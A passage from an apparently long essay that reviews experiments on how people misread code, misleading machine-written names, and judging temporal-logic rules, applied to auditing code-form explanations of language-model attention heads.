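So Python's designers removed some traps but not the general problem. In *Seeing confusion through a new lens*, Da Costa and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 Python beginners as they read code with and without atoms. According to Abdelsalam and colleagues' summary, the beginners needed more visual effort and had more difficulty when the atoms were there.

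### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Error counts don't show why people go wrong. Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, therefore gave eight of the original snippets each to 14 programmers, five students and nine professionals, and asked them to talk while they worked. One snippet looks harmless:

```c
int V1 = 013;
printf("%d\n", V1);
```

The first line stores `013` and the second prints it as an ordinary decimal. The program prints 11, although 13 is the obvious answer, because in C a leading zero means the number is in base 8, so `013` is one eight and three ones. Two students got this wrong. One had never seen the notation and reasoned that the computer didn't need to store the zero. The other knew that some languages use the notation but guessed that C did not. When told the number was in base 8, he still couldn't convert it and answered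 nine.

The 14 programmers made 17 mistakes in 112 attempts, all of them on snippets that the researchers had designed to confuse. Students were wrong in 14 of their 40 attempts (35%) and professionals in three of their 72 (4%). Only ten of the 17 mistakes came purely from the pattern that the snippet was supposed to test. The snippet on the order of logical operations, for instance, contained this condition:

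`0 && 1 || 2`

In C, `&&` means "and", `||` means "or", 0 counts as false, and every other number counts as true. C evaluates `&&` first, so "0 and 1" gives false, then "false or 2" gives true, and the condition holds. Two students got it wrong, one because they didn't believe that 2 could count as true, and the other because they thought a condition had to mention a variable. Neither mistake involved the order of operations.

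A professional got the same snippet right but misunderstood the rule it tested. He believed that `&&` and `||` have equal precedence and that the computer works from left to right, which gives the correct result for this condition. But his rule would make `2 || 1 && 0` false, when it is actually true.

He made no errors in the session. To answer a question about another snippet, he only needed to see that dividing 10 by 3 leaves a remainder, and he did. But when the researchers asked him what the remainder was, he counted on his fingers and still wasn't sure. Gopstein and colleagues conclude that such experiments may underestimate misunderstanding, and they question whether correct answers are enough to measure comprehension.

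Python also gives "and" precedence over "or", so the professional's mistake could easily carry over to a code-form explanation. Suppose a program for an attention head contains the condition `is_verb or is_noun and i > 0`, where `i` is the word's position, counting from zero. Someone reading from left to right would conclude that the first word of a text never qualifies, but it does whenever it is a verb. An examiner who tested this reader only on texts that begin with "The" would miss the mistake, because "The" is neither a verb nor a noun and every answer would be right.

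### Reading what a language model wrote

*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested beginners on code written by a language model. The 32 students had each completed one introductory Python course. In each of five tasks, they first read a description of what a function should do and predicted its output for three inputs. They then read a function that Code Llama had written for the same problem and predicted what it would actually return for those inputs. Half the functions were faulty, and the researchers warned the students that there might be bugs.

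A task counted as a success only if all three predictions were right. Students succeeded with the description in 59.3% of the 160 tasks and with the code in 32.5%. Understanding the problem helped, but students who got the description right still failed on the code more than half the time.

One of the problems was to reverse the letters of every word in a list and then sort the list. A faulty solution went roughly like this:

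```python
def reverse_words(words):
    backwards = [w[::-1] for w in words]
    backwards.sort()
    return [w[::-1] for w in backwards]
```

The expression `w[::-1]` gives a word spelled backwards. From "cat" and "dog", the second line makes "tac" and "god", and the third sorts them into "god", "tac", which is the answer the description asks for. But the last line reverses the words again, so the function returns "dog", "cat". A reader who knows the function's purpose and sees words reversed and a list sorted has found every beacon they were looking for and can easily stop there.

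Many of the students apparently did this. Of the 32, 29 gave the same output for the code as for the description at least once when the code returned something else. Only three said they had assumed the code would work. Zi and colleagues suspect automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output, but some students may have been unable to follow the code and given the only answer they had. More than half reported Python features they had never seen before, such as `w[::-1]`.

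Code Llama is a weak model by current standards. A better one would write fewer faulty functions, but they might not be easier to understand. Zi and colleagues found that the code students had called unfamiliar was generally short, idiomatic Python, the kind that experienced programmers prefer. An auditor would know the idioms, but an auditor given a model-written program and a statement of its purpose is otherwise in much the same position as these students, and knowing Python doesn't prevent someone from reading the stated purpose into the code.

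### Functions with the cues removed

Nguyen and colleagues removed the cues by obfuscating 20 Python and JavaScript functions, each under 15 lines. Obfuscation makes code harder to read without changing what it does. One version had meaningless names and another had plausible but misleading ones. In a third, they broke up the order of the steps so that the reader had to reconstruct it, and a fourth combined this with meaningless names. Fifty computer science students made 600 predictions in total about what the functions would return.

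| Version | Right, JavaScript | Right, Python | Right, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 43.3% | 37.5% | 40.5% |
| Meaningless names | 21.3% | 52.5% | 38.7% |
| Misleading names | 26.2% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Steps rearranged | 25.8% | 42.6% | 34.1% |
| Meaningless names, steps rearranged | 15.9% | 48.2% | 31.1% |

The top row may be the most worrying. Students were wrong more often than right about code that fits on half a page, even though only the function's name was disguised. Some of these errors come from inexperience, since 14 of the 50 had never used Python and 16 had never used JavaScript.

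The differences between versions are less certain than they look. Accuracy fell from 40.5% (53 of 131 answers) to 31.1% (37 of 119), but by a simple calculation, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in eight if the two versions were equally hard. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Python readers did better without the original names because those names had encouraged careless guessing. That would fit the theory of top-down reading, but with only about 60 answers in each cell, the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

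The timings are more informative. Students averaged 140 seconds on the original code and about a minute more on the disguised versions. Many wrong answers came within 50 seconds. When the names were misleading, correct answers took longer than wrong ones in both languages, presumably because students who believed the names answered quickly. Taking longer helped only up to a point, and the slowest answers were mostly wrong.

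One function resembled the Fibonacci sequence, but it added the previous three numbers instead of the previous two. The right answer for the given input was 927. Of twelve students who saw the code with its steps in their normal order, one got it right. Most of the others answered with a number close to the input or a small Fibonacci number. They may have mistaken the function for the Fibonacci sequence, or guessed because the calculation needed so much addition.

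### Can a formula pick out readable code?

A researcher who extracts many candidate programs from a network would like to choose the most readable one automatically. Programmers have long had formulas that might help. The simplest counts lines, and another, cyclomatic complexity, depends on how many separate paths a computer can take through the code. Scalabrino and colleagues compared 121 measures of code and of its readers' experience with how well people understood 50 methods from real Java projects. *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2026) reports that the correlations were small.

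In Scalabrino and colleagues' data, 50 students and 13 professionals made 440 judgements about whether they understood a method. In 304 cases the reader claimed to understand it, but in 89 of those (29%) the reader then answered no more than one of three questions about it correctly. Here people overrated their understanding of code that was in front of them, whereas the earlier evidence on illusions of understanding concerned zippers and can openers. Feitelson doubts that the questions, which asked about such things as the purpose of a call to another function, test full understanding. If he is right, the true share of mistaken claims could well be higher, since a reader might answer such questions correctly and still misunderstand the method.

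Weak measures might still be useful in combination, and several researchers have argued for combining them through machine learning. De Silva and colleagues tested this with six standard techniques. They also added the number of false alarms that a piece of code triggers in verifiers, which are tools that try to prove that a program is free of certain errors. Adding this number produced no significant improvement, and 47% of the trained models did worse than a naive baseline. It was a reasonable measure to try, because a verifier has to analyze what code does and not only how it looks, and an earlier analysis by Feldman and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.23 between false alarms and how difficult people found the code.

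Whether a reader will wrongly believe they have understood the code may be both the hardest outcome to predict and the one that matters most to an auditor. De Silva and colleagues scored predictions with a weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. Their best score for this outcome was 0.702, while a rule that always predicted "this reader is not deceived" would score about 0.708 on the same data. The models were better at predicting whether readers would claim to understand, but a program chosen on that basis would be one that people feel they understand, whether or not they do.

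In three rows of the table of atoms above, the plainer version is longer because it adds brackets or splits a calculation into two statements, so a method that favors the shortest program will tend to pick the confusing version. It would be safer to tell whatever writes the program to avoid the patterns that experiments have shown to confuse people, even if that adds a few lines.

Language models offer another way to find confusing code. *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024) recorded programmers' brain activity as they read snippets with and without atoms of confusion. About 600 milliseconds after a reader's eyes landed on confusing code, a particular electrical response appeared at the front of the head. People show the same response to a sentence with an unexpected but sensible ending. Abdelsalam and colleagues used these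 recordings and found that a language model's perplexity rose at the same places in the code, and tended to rise more where the human response was stronger.

Perplexity could therefore help flag awkward passages, but because it measures surprise, it could miss code like `reverse_words`, which students misread because it looked just as they expected. The choice of model also matters. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested small language models on the functions from the obfuscation experiment. Models trained to reason step by step did worse on roughly the same functions that people found hard. For models trained mainly to follow instructions or write code, the correlation with human difficulty was close to zero.

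### Students and short snippets

Most of the readers in these experiments were students, and auditors should do better. The professionals who thought aloud made far fewer mistakes than the students, though they were working in a language they used for a living. But one professional with 39 years of programming experience made two of the group's three errors. One came from a wrong belief about how C evaluates "or", and the other was a slip in which he worked out two values correctly but reported them in the wrong order.

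The size of the code limits the findings more. Scalabrino and colleagues' methods were at most 75 lines long, and the functions and snippets in the other main experiments were far shorter. Code this short is a reasonable match for the three-line program that Huang and colleagues extracted, or for a function that describes one attention head, but a poor match for the 300-line sorting program that Friedman and colleagues extracted, and a worse one for a library of 1,664 functions. Feitelson points out that people come to understand a large system over days or months, and that a short experiment can capture at most one step of the process. An auditor with more time could correct an early misreading, or could keep relying on it for weeks.

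## Do names and comments written by a machine help or mislead?

A misreading often begins with a name, as it did for the programmers who trusted a variable called `max`. In ordinary software, the person who chose the name at least knew what the code was for. A network's weights have no names, so a tool that explains the network as code has to make up every identifier (the name of a variable, function or type) and every docstring (the plain-language note at the head of a function that describes its purpose). Each is a guess about what part of the network does.

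Some tools involve less guesswork than others. Huang and colleagues take names from a fixed library of primitives defined before anyone looked at the model. Where no primitive fits, they leave a table of numbers unnamed. Hayes and colleagues gave Claude much more freedom to describe its own programs, but they scored each program only on the attention pattern it produced, so a docstring could be wrong without affecting the score.

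### One function, three sets of names

For each word in a text, this function finds the most recent earlier copy of the same word. If there is none, it returns position 0.

```python
def attend_to_latest_repeat(words):
    latest_repeat = {}
    for i in range(len(words)):
        latest_repeat[i] = 0
        for earlier in range(i):
            if words[earlier] == words[i]:
                latest_repeat[i] = earlier
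    return latest_repeat
```

In "the cat saw the dog and the bird", the word "the" stands at positions 0, 3 and 6. For the third "the", the inner loop stores 0 and then overwrites it with 3. A reader who trusts the name will correctly predict 3 without following the loop.

With meaningless names, the same function looks like this:

```python
def f(a):
    b = {}
    for c in range(len(a)):
        b[c] = 0
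        for d in range(c):
            if a[d] == a[c]:
                b[c] = d
    return b
```

Nothing here suggests words or attention. The reader has to trace both loops, which is slow and may lead to mistakes, but no name suggests a particular wrong answer.

The third version is misleading, though it differs from the first only in saying "first mention" instead of "latest repeat":

```python
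def attend_to_first_mention(words):
    first_mention = {}
    for i in range(len(words)):
        first_mention[i] = 0
        for earlier in range(i):
            if words[earlier] == words[i]:
                first_mention[i] = earlier
    return first_mention
```

A reader who trusts this name will predict 0 for the third "the". The mistake is easy to make because a function that did find the first mention could look almost the same, with one extra line to stop the inner loop at the first match. Testing the reader on "the cat saw the dog" would not expose the mistake, because the second "the" has only one earlier copy, which is both the first and the most recent.

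### How much good names help

Accurate names seem to speed up reading. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2019), in *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend*, asked 72 professional developers to find faults in 15-line functions whose identifiers were full words, abbreviations or single letters. The median developer was 21% faster with words than with letters and 13% faster than with abbreviations. Abbreviations were no better than letters. The names made no significant difference when the fault was only a missing bracket or semicolon, so they seem to help developers understand what code means rather than scan it.

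*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (Schankin, Berger and colleagues, 2018) compared short names such as `input` with longer ones such as `notConverted`. The 88 Java programmers in the study found faults about 14% faster (some 30 seconds) with the longer names, but failed to find them about as often. The difference in speed was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The more experienced half improved from 208 seconds to 160 while the others barely changed, although Schankin and colleagues note that their analysis can't show that the two groups differ. Feitelson objects that a reader could suspect the fault in one of the test programs without understanding the rest of the code, because the program contained a function for capitalising words that it never used.

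Both teams wrote the names themselves and knew they were accurate. They also began each piece of code with a comment describing what it should do, and they left out participants who could not find the fault in three attempts. The percentages therefore cover only readers who found the fault with the help of accurate names and a description of the code's purpose. An auditor cannot count on these conditions.

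Other evidence is weaker. The experiments in *Meaningful identifier names* (2017) found no significant effect of variable names on people's ability to modify code. Shape of Code (2026), a software engineering blog, reports almost no experimental evidence on naming. That slightly understates the evidence from the two experiments above, but the effects they found are modest.

Hofmeister and colleagues give an example of how names can expose a fault. If a login function compares a password with a user name, the line looks wrong when the variables have proper names and harmless when they are single letters. The names help because they show what the programmer intended, which differs from what the code does. In a code-form explanation, however, the same tool writes both the names and the code from the same data. If Claude misjudges an attention head, its names and code will probably match, and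 both will be wrong.

### When single letters did better

In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to work out what six methods from widely used Java libraries did, with the methods' own names hidden. For each method, some developers saw the original variable names. The others saw single letters instead and, after giving an answer, saw the real names in two stages.

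| Method | Minutes, original names | Minutes, letters first | Failures with original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | 2.5–8 | 7–19 | None |
| `indexOfAny` | 2–7 | 12.5–22 | None |
| `substringsBetween` | 6–15 | 15–18 | None |
| `repeat` | 3.5–6.5 | 5–11 | None |
| `replaceChars` | 4.5–10 | 8–12 | Two wrong answers |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | Similar | Similar | One wrong answer, one gave up |

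The original names clearly saved time on the first three methods. But every developer who started with letters eventually got every method right, while some who started with the original names did not.

The method `replaceChars` takes a text and two strings, named `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. It replaces each character of the text that appears in the first string with the character at the same position in the second. Given "banana", "an" and "xy", it turns every "a" into "x" and every "n" into "y", which makes "bxyxyx". Three of the four developers who saw the original names thought at first that the method replaced one whole string with another, which would make "bxyxya", and two of them never changed their minds. In `abbreviateMiddle`, a variable whose name suggests a target string holds a number.

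Avidan and Feitelson did not choose these methods for their bad names, which they noticed only after seeing the results. Still, only a handful of developers read each version, and those who started with letters did not have to rely on letters alone. With `replaceChars`, seeing the names of either the inputs or the other variables was always enough for them to reach the right answer. The experiment may therefore show the value of studying code before seeing its names more than the value of having no names.

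It also shows that a good name can help. Everyone who first saw `reverse` with letters in place of names missed that the range stops just before its end position, even though the code contains a `- 1`. They noticed only when they saw the name `endIndexExclusive`.

### Why there is no correct name to recover

People seldom choose the same name for the same thing. In experiments with 334 students and professional developers, Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021, *How Developers Choose Names*) found that the median chance of two people choosing the same name was 6.9% across 47 naming questions. However, most people understood a name once somebody had chosen it.

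The wording of the task influenced the names people chose. In a question about credit card rewards, nearly everyone who read an English description containing the word "benefit" used that word in the name. People who read the description in Hebrew also came up with "treat", "gift" and "bonus".

In *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024), Alpern, Lazer and colleagues repeated the work with a task closer to what a decompiler or Claude has to do. They gave people code with meaningless variable names and asked for better ones. Again, two people rarely chose the same name. Participants disagreed about which ideas the name should include as well as which words to use.

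Asking for longer, more detailed names did not produce better ones. A method from the earlier study did help. In it, people first choose the ideas to include, then a word for each, and then their order. The method might also help a language model, but neither team tested that.

### Machine-written names in decompiled software

The closest test of machine-written names comes from reverse engineering, where people work out what a program does without its source code. Compiling a program usually removes its variable names. A decompiler can turn the compiled program back into something like source code, but with placeholder names such as `a1` and `v5`. DIRTY, a machine-learning tool, predicts each variable's original name and type (the kind of value it holds).

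*A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether DIRTY's guesses help. All 40 participants had experience of reverse engineering; 30 were students, nine were professionals and one was unemployed. Each read four functions of up to 50 lines from open-source software and answered two questions about each, such as what value a variable would have at a certain line or what a stretch of code was for. For each function, participants saw either the decompiler's plain output or the same code with DIRTY's names and types, chosen at random.

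Overall, the annotations made no measurable difference to accuracy. The best estimate is that they lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 7%, but a simple calculation from the reported error gives a plausible range from 40% lower to 45% higher. Readers of annotated code took an average of 26 seconds longer per question, which could also be chance. The study had too few functions and participants to rule out a fair amount of benefit or harm from the annotations.

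The results differed quite a lot across the four functions. Participants answered correctly more often with annotated code for a function that joins two file paths and for one that copies data and sometimes converts it. On one question about an array, though, participants with annotations took over three and a half minutes longer to reach the correct answer. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to DIRTY naming a variable `ret`. Programmers normally give that name to the value a function returns, but the function never returned this variable.

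The clearest harm came from a function that visits every item in a tree-shaped data structure and calls a second function on each. Yang and colleagues told participants that the three inputs were the tree, the function to call and some extra information, and asked which was which. One line settles the question. In the plain output, it is:

`v5 = a2(a3, a1);`

In this notation, the name in front of the brackets is the function being called, so `a2` is the function and `a3` is the extra information. DIRTY's version has the same structure:

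`ret = (e)(cmp, t);`

Here `e` is the function. DIRTY correctly predicted that one of the inputs was a function, but it labelled the wrong one. It named the extra information `cmp`, a common abbreviation for "compare", and gave it a type meant for comparison functions. Almost everyone with the plain output answered correctly, while nearly half of those with annotations got it wrong. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.011).

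### Trusting the label

Yang and colleagues also asked participants how they reached their answers. Those who got the tree question right despite the annotations said they had looked at how the code used each input, and one said he had ignored the types. Those who got it wrong tended to rely on the labels, and one of them wrote that "the main giveaway is the naming."

Across all four functions, participants who answered wrongly rated DIRTY's types as more helpful than those who answered correctly did (p = 0.025). This fits the idea that trust leads to mistakes, but the correlation was only about 0.10, and the one for variable names was not significant. Participants also gave their ratings after answering. The function that copies data may explain part of the correlation, because participants did well on it with annotations but disliked its types. The tree question is better evidence, since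 participants' own explanations show how the label misled them.

Participants rated DIRTY's variable names as much more helpful than the decompiler's placeholders, but their answers were no more accurate. They did not rate its types as significantly more helpful. So if auditors said a library with descriptive names was clearer than one without, that would be weak evidence that they understood it better.

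Developers often grade these tools by how closely the recovered names resemble the originals. Yang and colleagues compared several of these similarity scores with how well participants had done on the annotated code, and had 12 expert programmers rate the similarity.

| Measure of similarity to the original | Correlation with correct answers | Correlation with time taken |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, codeBLEU and VarCLR (each) | 0.08, not significant | 0.26 |
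| Jaccard similarity | −0.22 | 0.52 |
| BERTScore | 0.23 | 0.01, not significant |
| Experts' rating of variable names | −0.12 | 0.26 |
| Experts' rating of types | 0.05, not significant | 0.11 |

The scores had a mixed relationship with comprehension, though Yang and colleagues summarize it as a lack of correlation. Higher scores on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, were associated with more correct answers, while higher Jaccard similarity, which compares short sequences of characters, was associated with fewer. Higher scores on most measures were also associated with longer times, as if better names slowed people down.

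These results are not solid, because each measure gave only one score for each of four functions. If the function with the most faithful names was also the hardest, faithful names would appear to reduce comprehension. The results therefore can't show that better names hurt comprehension, though they also give no good reason to think that a higher similarity score means better comprehension. Resemblance to the original names is also a doubtful goal, because two programmers would rarely choose the same name and a neural network has no original names.

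DIRTY dates from 2022, and a current language model would probably name things better. Wrong names would then be rarer, but readers might also check them less, and Yang and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how the two effects would balance. An auditor of the attention-head library is also in a worse position than the readers in that experiment, because Claude guessed the library's code as well as its labels. In the experiment only the labels were guesses, since a decompiler works from a program's actual instructions.

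### Labels in the attention-head library

Developers in Avidan and Feitelson's study found the names of a method's inputs more useful than the names of its other variables in 79% of cases. Input names give readers little help in the library, because the prompt that Hayes and colleagues published required Claude to call its function `predict_attention_map` and give it a single input, `sentence`. A program for a head that follows grammar therefore has the same function name and input as a program for a head that looks at the first word. That leaves the docstring, the comments and the remaining variable names to describe how the programs differ.

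The prompt suggested patterns to look for, which may also have influenced those descriptions. If Claude responds to wording as Feitelson and colleagues' participants did, some of its labels may echo the suggestions. Hayes and colleagues did not test for this.

For nearly all the heads in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, the best-fitting program is one Claude wrote for another head. Its docstring may still describe the code correctly, and may describe both heads if they behave alike. But if the program fits the head only moderately well, the docstring could miss a large part of what the head does.

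A label can be accurate and still leave out most of what an attention head does. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on how neural networks work, examined a head known for tracking the width of a line of text by counting characters since the last line break. They identified three behaviours, and only one, linking a line break to an earlier one, fits that description. When the model splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", the head also links the second piece to the first, and it often links the pieces of long words in the same way. An auditor who read only the label "line width" would not expect the head to respond to years or long words.

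To give an overview of head types, Hayes and colleagues also had a language model sort the programs into six categories by their docstrings, then coloured each head by the category of its best-fitting program. In GPT-2, programs that attend to the first word dominate the early layers, and grammatical ones are more common in the middle layers. This overview is even less direct evidence of what the heads do, because the colours reflect how a language model classified descriptions of programs, most of which Claude had written for other heads.

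Hayes and colleagues warn that their categories may hide significant differences in behaviour. They give the example of heads in Llama-3B that mostly attend to the first word but occasionally do something else. They also tested whether different categories predicted different attention. A model passed if the average patterns of every pair of categories had an IoU below 0.4. All three models they tested failed, so each had at least two categories with different labels that predicted rather similar attention.

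### Checking three programs against their stated purpose

Hayes and colleagues promise to release their code. *ViewLLM*, by Hayes, Andreas and Li, describes an earlier version of the project and includes three complete programs, each with a comment on its purpose. At the time, the project combined hand-written and generated programs, so a person may have written these. They are not from the final library, but they are short enough to compare with their comments line by line.

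The first comment describes a head in which each token (a word or piece of a word) attends only to the next token. The code does this for every token except the first, which attends to itself, and the last, which attends to the first. These exceptions are small, but the program also labels its result "Next Head Attention Pattern", which a reader could reasonably think refers to the next head.

The second program is meant to link words that are grammatically related. It uses each word's position in the sentence as its token position, which works only if every word is a single token. If the model splits the second word into two tokens, the program puts the links for every later word one position too early. It also leaves the last position before the end marker with no links, and then divides by zero there. The comment doesn't mention that the program needs every word to be a single token.

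The third program has the most misleading label. According to its comment, it spreads attention evenly over upcoming punctuation. To find punctuation, it uses this test:

`any(p in tok for p in punctuation_set)`

The program treats any token that contains a punctuation character as punctuation. Of the four models in the later study, only BERT can look ahead to upcoming words. BERT's software ends each text with a marker in square brackets and puts two hash signs in front of the later pieces of a split word. Brackets and hash signs are both in the punctuation set, so the program counts the end marker and many word pieces as punctuation.

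In "the cat sat down", which has no punctuation, the program sends nearly all of each word's attention to the end marker. If the sentence ends with a full stop, the end marker still gets half of the attention. A head that attended only to the end marker could therefore match this program well on unpunctuated text, but an auditor who read the comment would conclude that the head attends to punctuation.

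## Can readers tell when a program or a rule is wrong?

Each of the three *ViewLLM* programs came with a comment on its purpose, so a reader could check the code against that comment. An auditor often has no such statement and has to decide whether a program is right in every case it covers. The most direct evidence on whether people can do this comes from formal specifications, which state in precise logic what a system must or must not do.

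Engineers use formal specifications to control robots, and some machine-learning methods now produce them from examples of behaviour. Supporters present them as a readable alternative to neural networks because, as others argue for programs, every symbol has a fixed meaning and the whole is short enough to read. To look for evidence of this, *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described rules in temporal logic, the logic of events over time, as interpretable, explainable or transparent. Of the 25 relevant papers, three cited social-science research in support, and none had tested the claim on people other than the paper's own authors.

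### A rule that allows a win but does not guarantee one

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test using signal temporal logic (STL), which describes how quantities may change over time. For example, `G[0,4]` means "at every step from 0 to 4", and `F[0,10]` means "at some step from 0 to 10".

Suppose a robot starts at B on the map below. At each step it can wait or move one square up, down, left or right. It wins if it reaches the flag, marked with a star, by step 10 without entering R.

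```
B . . . *
. . R . .
```

An engineer gives the robot this rule:

```
G[0,4](robot is not on R)  and  F[0,10](robot is on the flag)
```

The rule is valid if every plan that obeys it wins. A robot that goes straight along the top row reaches the flag at step 4 without touching R, so its plan obeys the rule and wins. A reader who finds this plan and sees that the rule includes both the danger and the goal may well call the rule valid.

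But the ban on R ends after step 4. The robot can wait for three steps, move right twice, enter R at step 6 and still reach the flag at step 9. This plan also obeys the rule, but it loses. Changing the `4` to `10` fixes the rule.

One losing plan proves a rule invalid, but winning plans prove it valid only if they include every plan the rule permits. The same is true of correct outputs from a program.

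### Forty-five per cent

Siu and colleagues gave 62 adults harder puzzles of this kind. The participants came from a university's pool of volunteers and research groups in formal methods, the field that uses precise logic to specify and check systems. Thirteen rated themselves familiar with the field.

The puzzles used a game of capture the flag, in which the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 rules, each paired with a starting position. Participants could answer that a rule was valid, invalid because no plan could obey it, or invalid because a plan could obey it and still lose. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and the top scorer received a bonus.

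The rules appeared as raw formulas, English translations, and decision trees. The translations put each condition on its own line and used indentation to show which conditions belonged together. A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions, and machine-learning researchers often call this format inherently interpretable.

On average, participants got 45% of the answers right. Choosing at random among three answers would give 33%, but half of the rules in the full set were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

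The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English version. Reverse engineers likewise preferred DIRTY's variable names without answering more accurately. The result suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle, since the English version had none. Longer and more deeply nested rules were not significantly harder, though all the rules were fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

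Siu and colleagues caution against using the 45% figure to predict how people would do at work. The task was new to everyone, and a wrong answer cost participants only a small payment. Still, the rules were simpler than those most real robots would need. The result also matters for software that has been mathematically proven to obey a rule, because someone must still judge whether the rule is right.

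### Affirmation bias

More often than not, participants judged valid rules correctly but misjudged rules that allowed the blue team to lose. Both effects were large (Cohen's d of 0.82 and −1.12, where 0.8 is the usual threshold for a large effect). Siu and colleagues call this affirmation bias, a tendency to judge a rule correct whether or not it is.

Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. On the small map, that would mean noticing the direct route along the top row and never considering a robot that waits. They also cite older research showing that people take longer to process negative than positive information, and tend to avoid the effort. Whatever the cause, an auditor who makes these errors would let faulty rules through.

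The answer choices may have exaggerated the bias. Participants had one answer for "valid" but two for "invalid", each giving a different reason. Someone who rightly rejected a rule but chose the wrong reason presumably got no credit, which may account for some of the low score on faulty rules.

A follow-up from the same laboratory removed this problem by offering only "valid" and "invalid" as answers. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested 55 people on ten rules each, in a similar game with a single robot. To try to improve performance, they made some participants draw plans before answering. To call a rule valid, these participants had to draw three plans that obeyed it and won, and to call it invalid, one that obeyed it and lost. For one group, software also checked that each plan obeyed the rule.

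| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the rules only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew example plans | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew plans, with a software check | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, although those who drew plans spent about twice as long on the task. These figures leave out eight people who gave up and four who talked through their reasoning.

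Accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules this time, so the affirmation bias did not reappear. An experiment of this size could have missed a moderate bias, but the earlier finding now looks less secure. The evidence that people are poor at this kind of judgement is stronger, since both experiments found it.

The drawings also showed that some participants gave right answers for wrong reasons. In the group without the software check, 34% of the plans broke the rule they were supposed to obey. When a rule was faulty, people who correctly called it invalid were less likely to have drawn a plan that obeyed it than people who wrongly called it valid. Some participants had evidently rejected a faulty rule because of a losing plan that the rule forbids.

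One participant described a more promising approach, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught and ask whether the rule would stop it. On the small map, this question leads fairly quickly to the steps after the ban on R ends. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software generate plans that only just obey the rule, but did not test either idea.

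### Confidence when right and when wrong

Siu and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in each answer. People were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be of practical use (d = 0.09).

Participants who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, though the correlation was modest (0.28). The 13 who called themselves familiar with the field were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Thirteen people are too few to rule out a small difference, but experts with this pattern could not use their confidence to decide which answers to recheck.

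Siu and colleagues note that experts in formal methods don't necessarily practise checking rules by hand. They often use rules for other purposes, such as having software learn a system's properties. Their confidence may have come from knowing the notation well, which is a different skill from finding a plan that gets around a rule. Hurley and colleagues, whose participants included few experts, also found no significant difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

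### Easier questions about rules

People do much better when they only have to check one example. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), a relative of STL that describes the order of events without numbered time limits. They began the project after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew the logic, noticed it.

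Greenman and colleagues gave students and researchers three kinds of task. In the easiest, readers saw a rule and one sequence of events, such as lights going on and off, and said whether the sequence satisfied the rule. In the other two, they translated rules into English or English sentences into rules. All 29 researchers had used or studied linear temporal logic (LTL) before, and the students had learned it in a logic course.

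| Task | Errors, students | Errors, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Check one sequence against a rule | 13% | 3% |
| Translate a rule into English | 23–24% | 15% |
| Translate English into a rule | 47% | 28% |

The first row is calculated from the errors that Greenman and colleagues classified, 82 in 728 answers. Of those errors, 40 came from one misreading. In LTL, "red until blue" requires the blue light to come on eventually, but many readers accepted a sequence in which the red light stayed on forever and the blue one never came on. In everyday English, "until" doesn't always carry that guarantee, so the word can mislead readers like a badly chosen variable name.

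Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found a hint of the bias they had seen in their own experiment. Readers were right significantly more often than wrong in every case but one, which involved sequences that broke the rule.

The figures from the LTL and STL experiments are not directly comparable, because the readers, rules and number of possible answers differed. But readers made far more errors when judging a rule (35 or 55%) than when checking a sequence (3 or 13%), plausibly because judging a rule means considering every case it permits, while checking a sequence means following one case to its end.

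A code-form explanation falls between the two. It gives one output for each input, so a reader doesn't have to imagine many permitted behaviours at once. But the auditor still has to consider every input, and correctly predicting the output for a few sentences is closer to the LTL task.

### Planted faults in ordinary code

Programmers look for faults in code far more often than in temporal logic, and experiments on code have had more encouraging results. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, November 2026) reports an experiment with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with a language model's help. For a third task, they only read a description of what the code should do.

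The researchers then planted faults by hand, for instance by adding one to a number, reversing a condition or changing a plus to a minus. Participants received the altered code with its description and marked whatever looked wrong. Each piece of code they had produced themselves contained four faults. For the third task, they saw a solution that was new to them, which contained five. They knew there were faults but not how many, and they could not run the code.

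| Code | Faults found | Average time | Markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Produced with a language model | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

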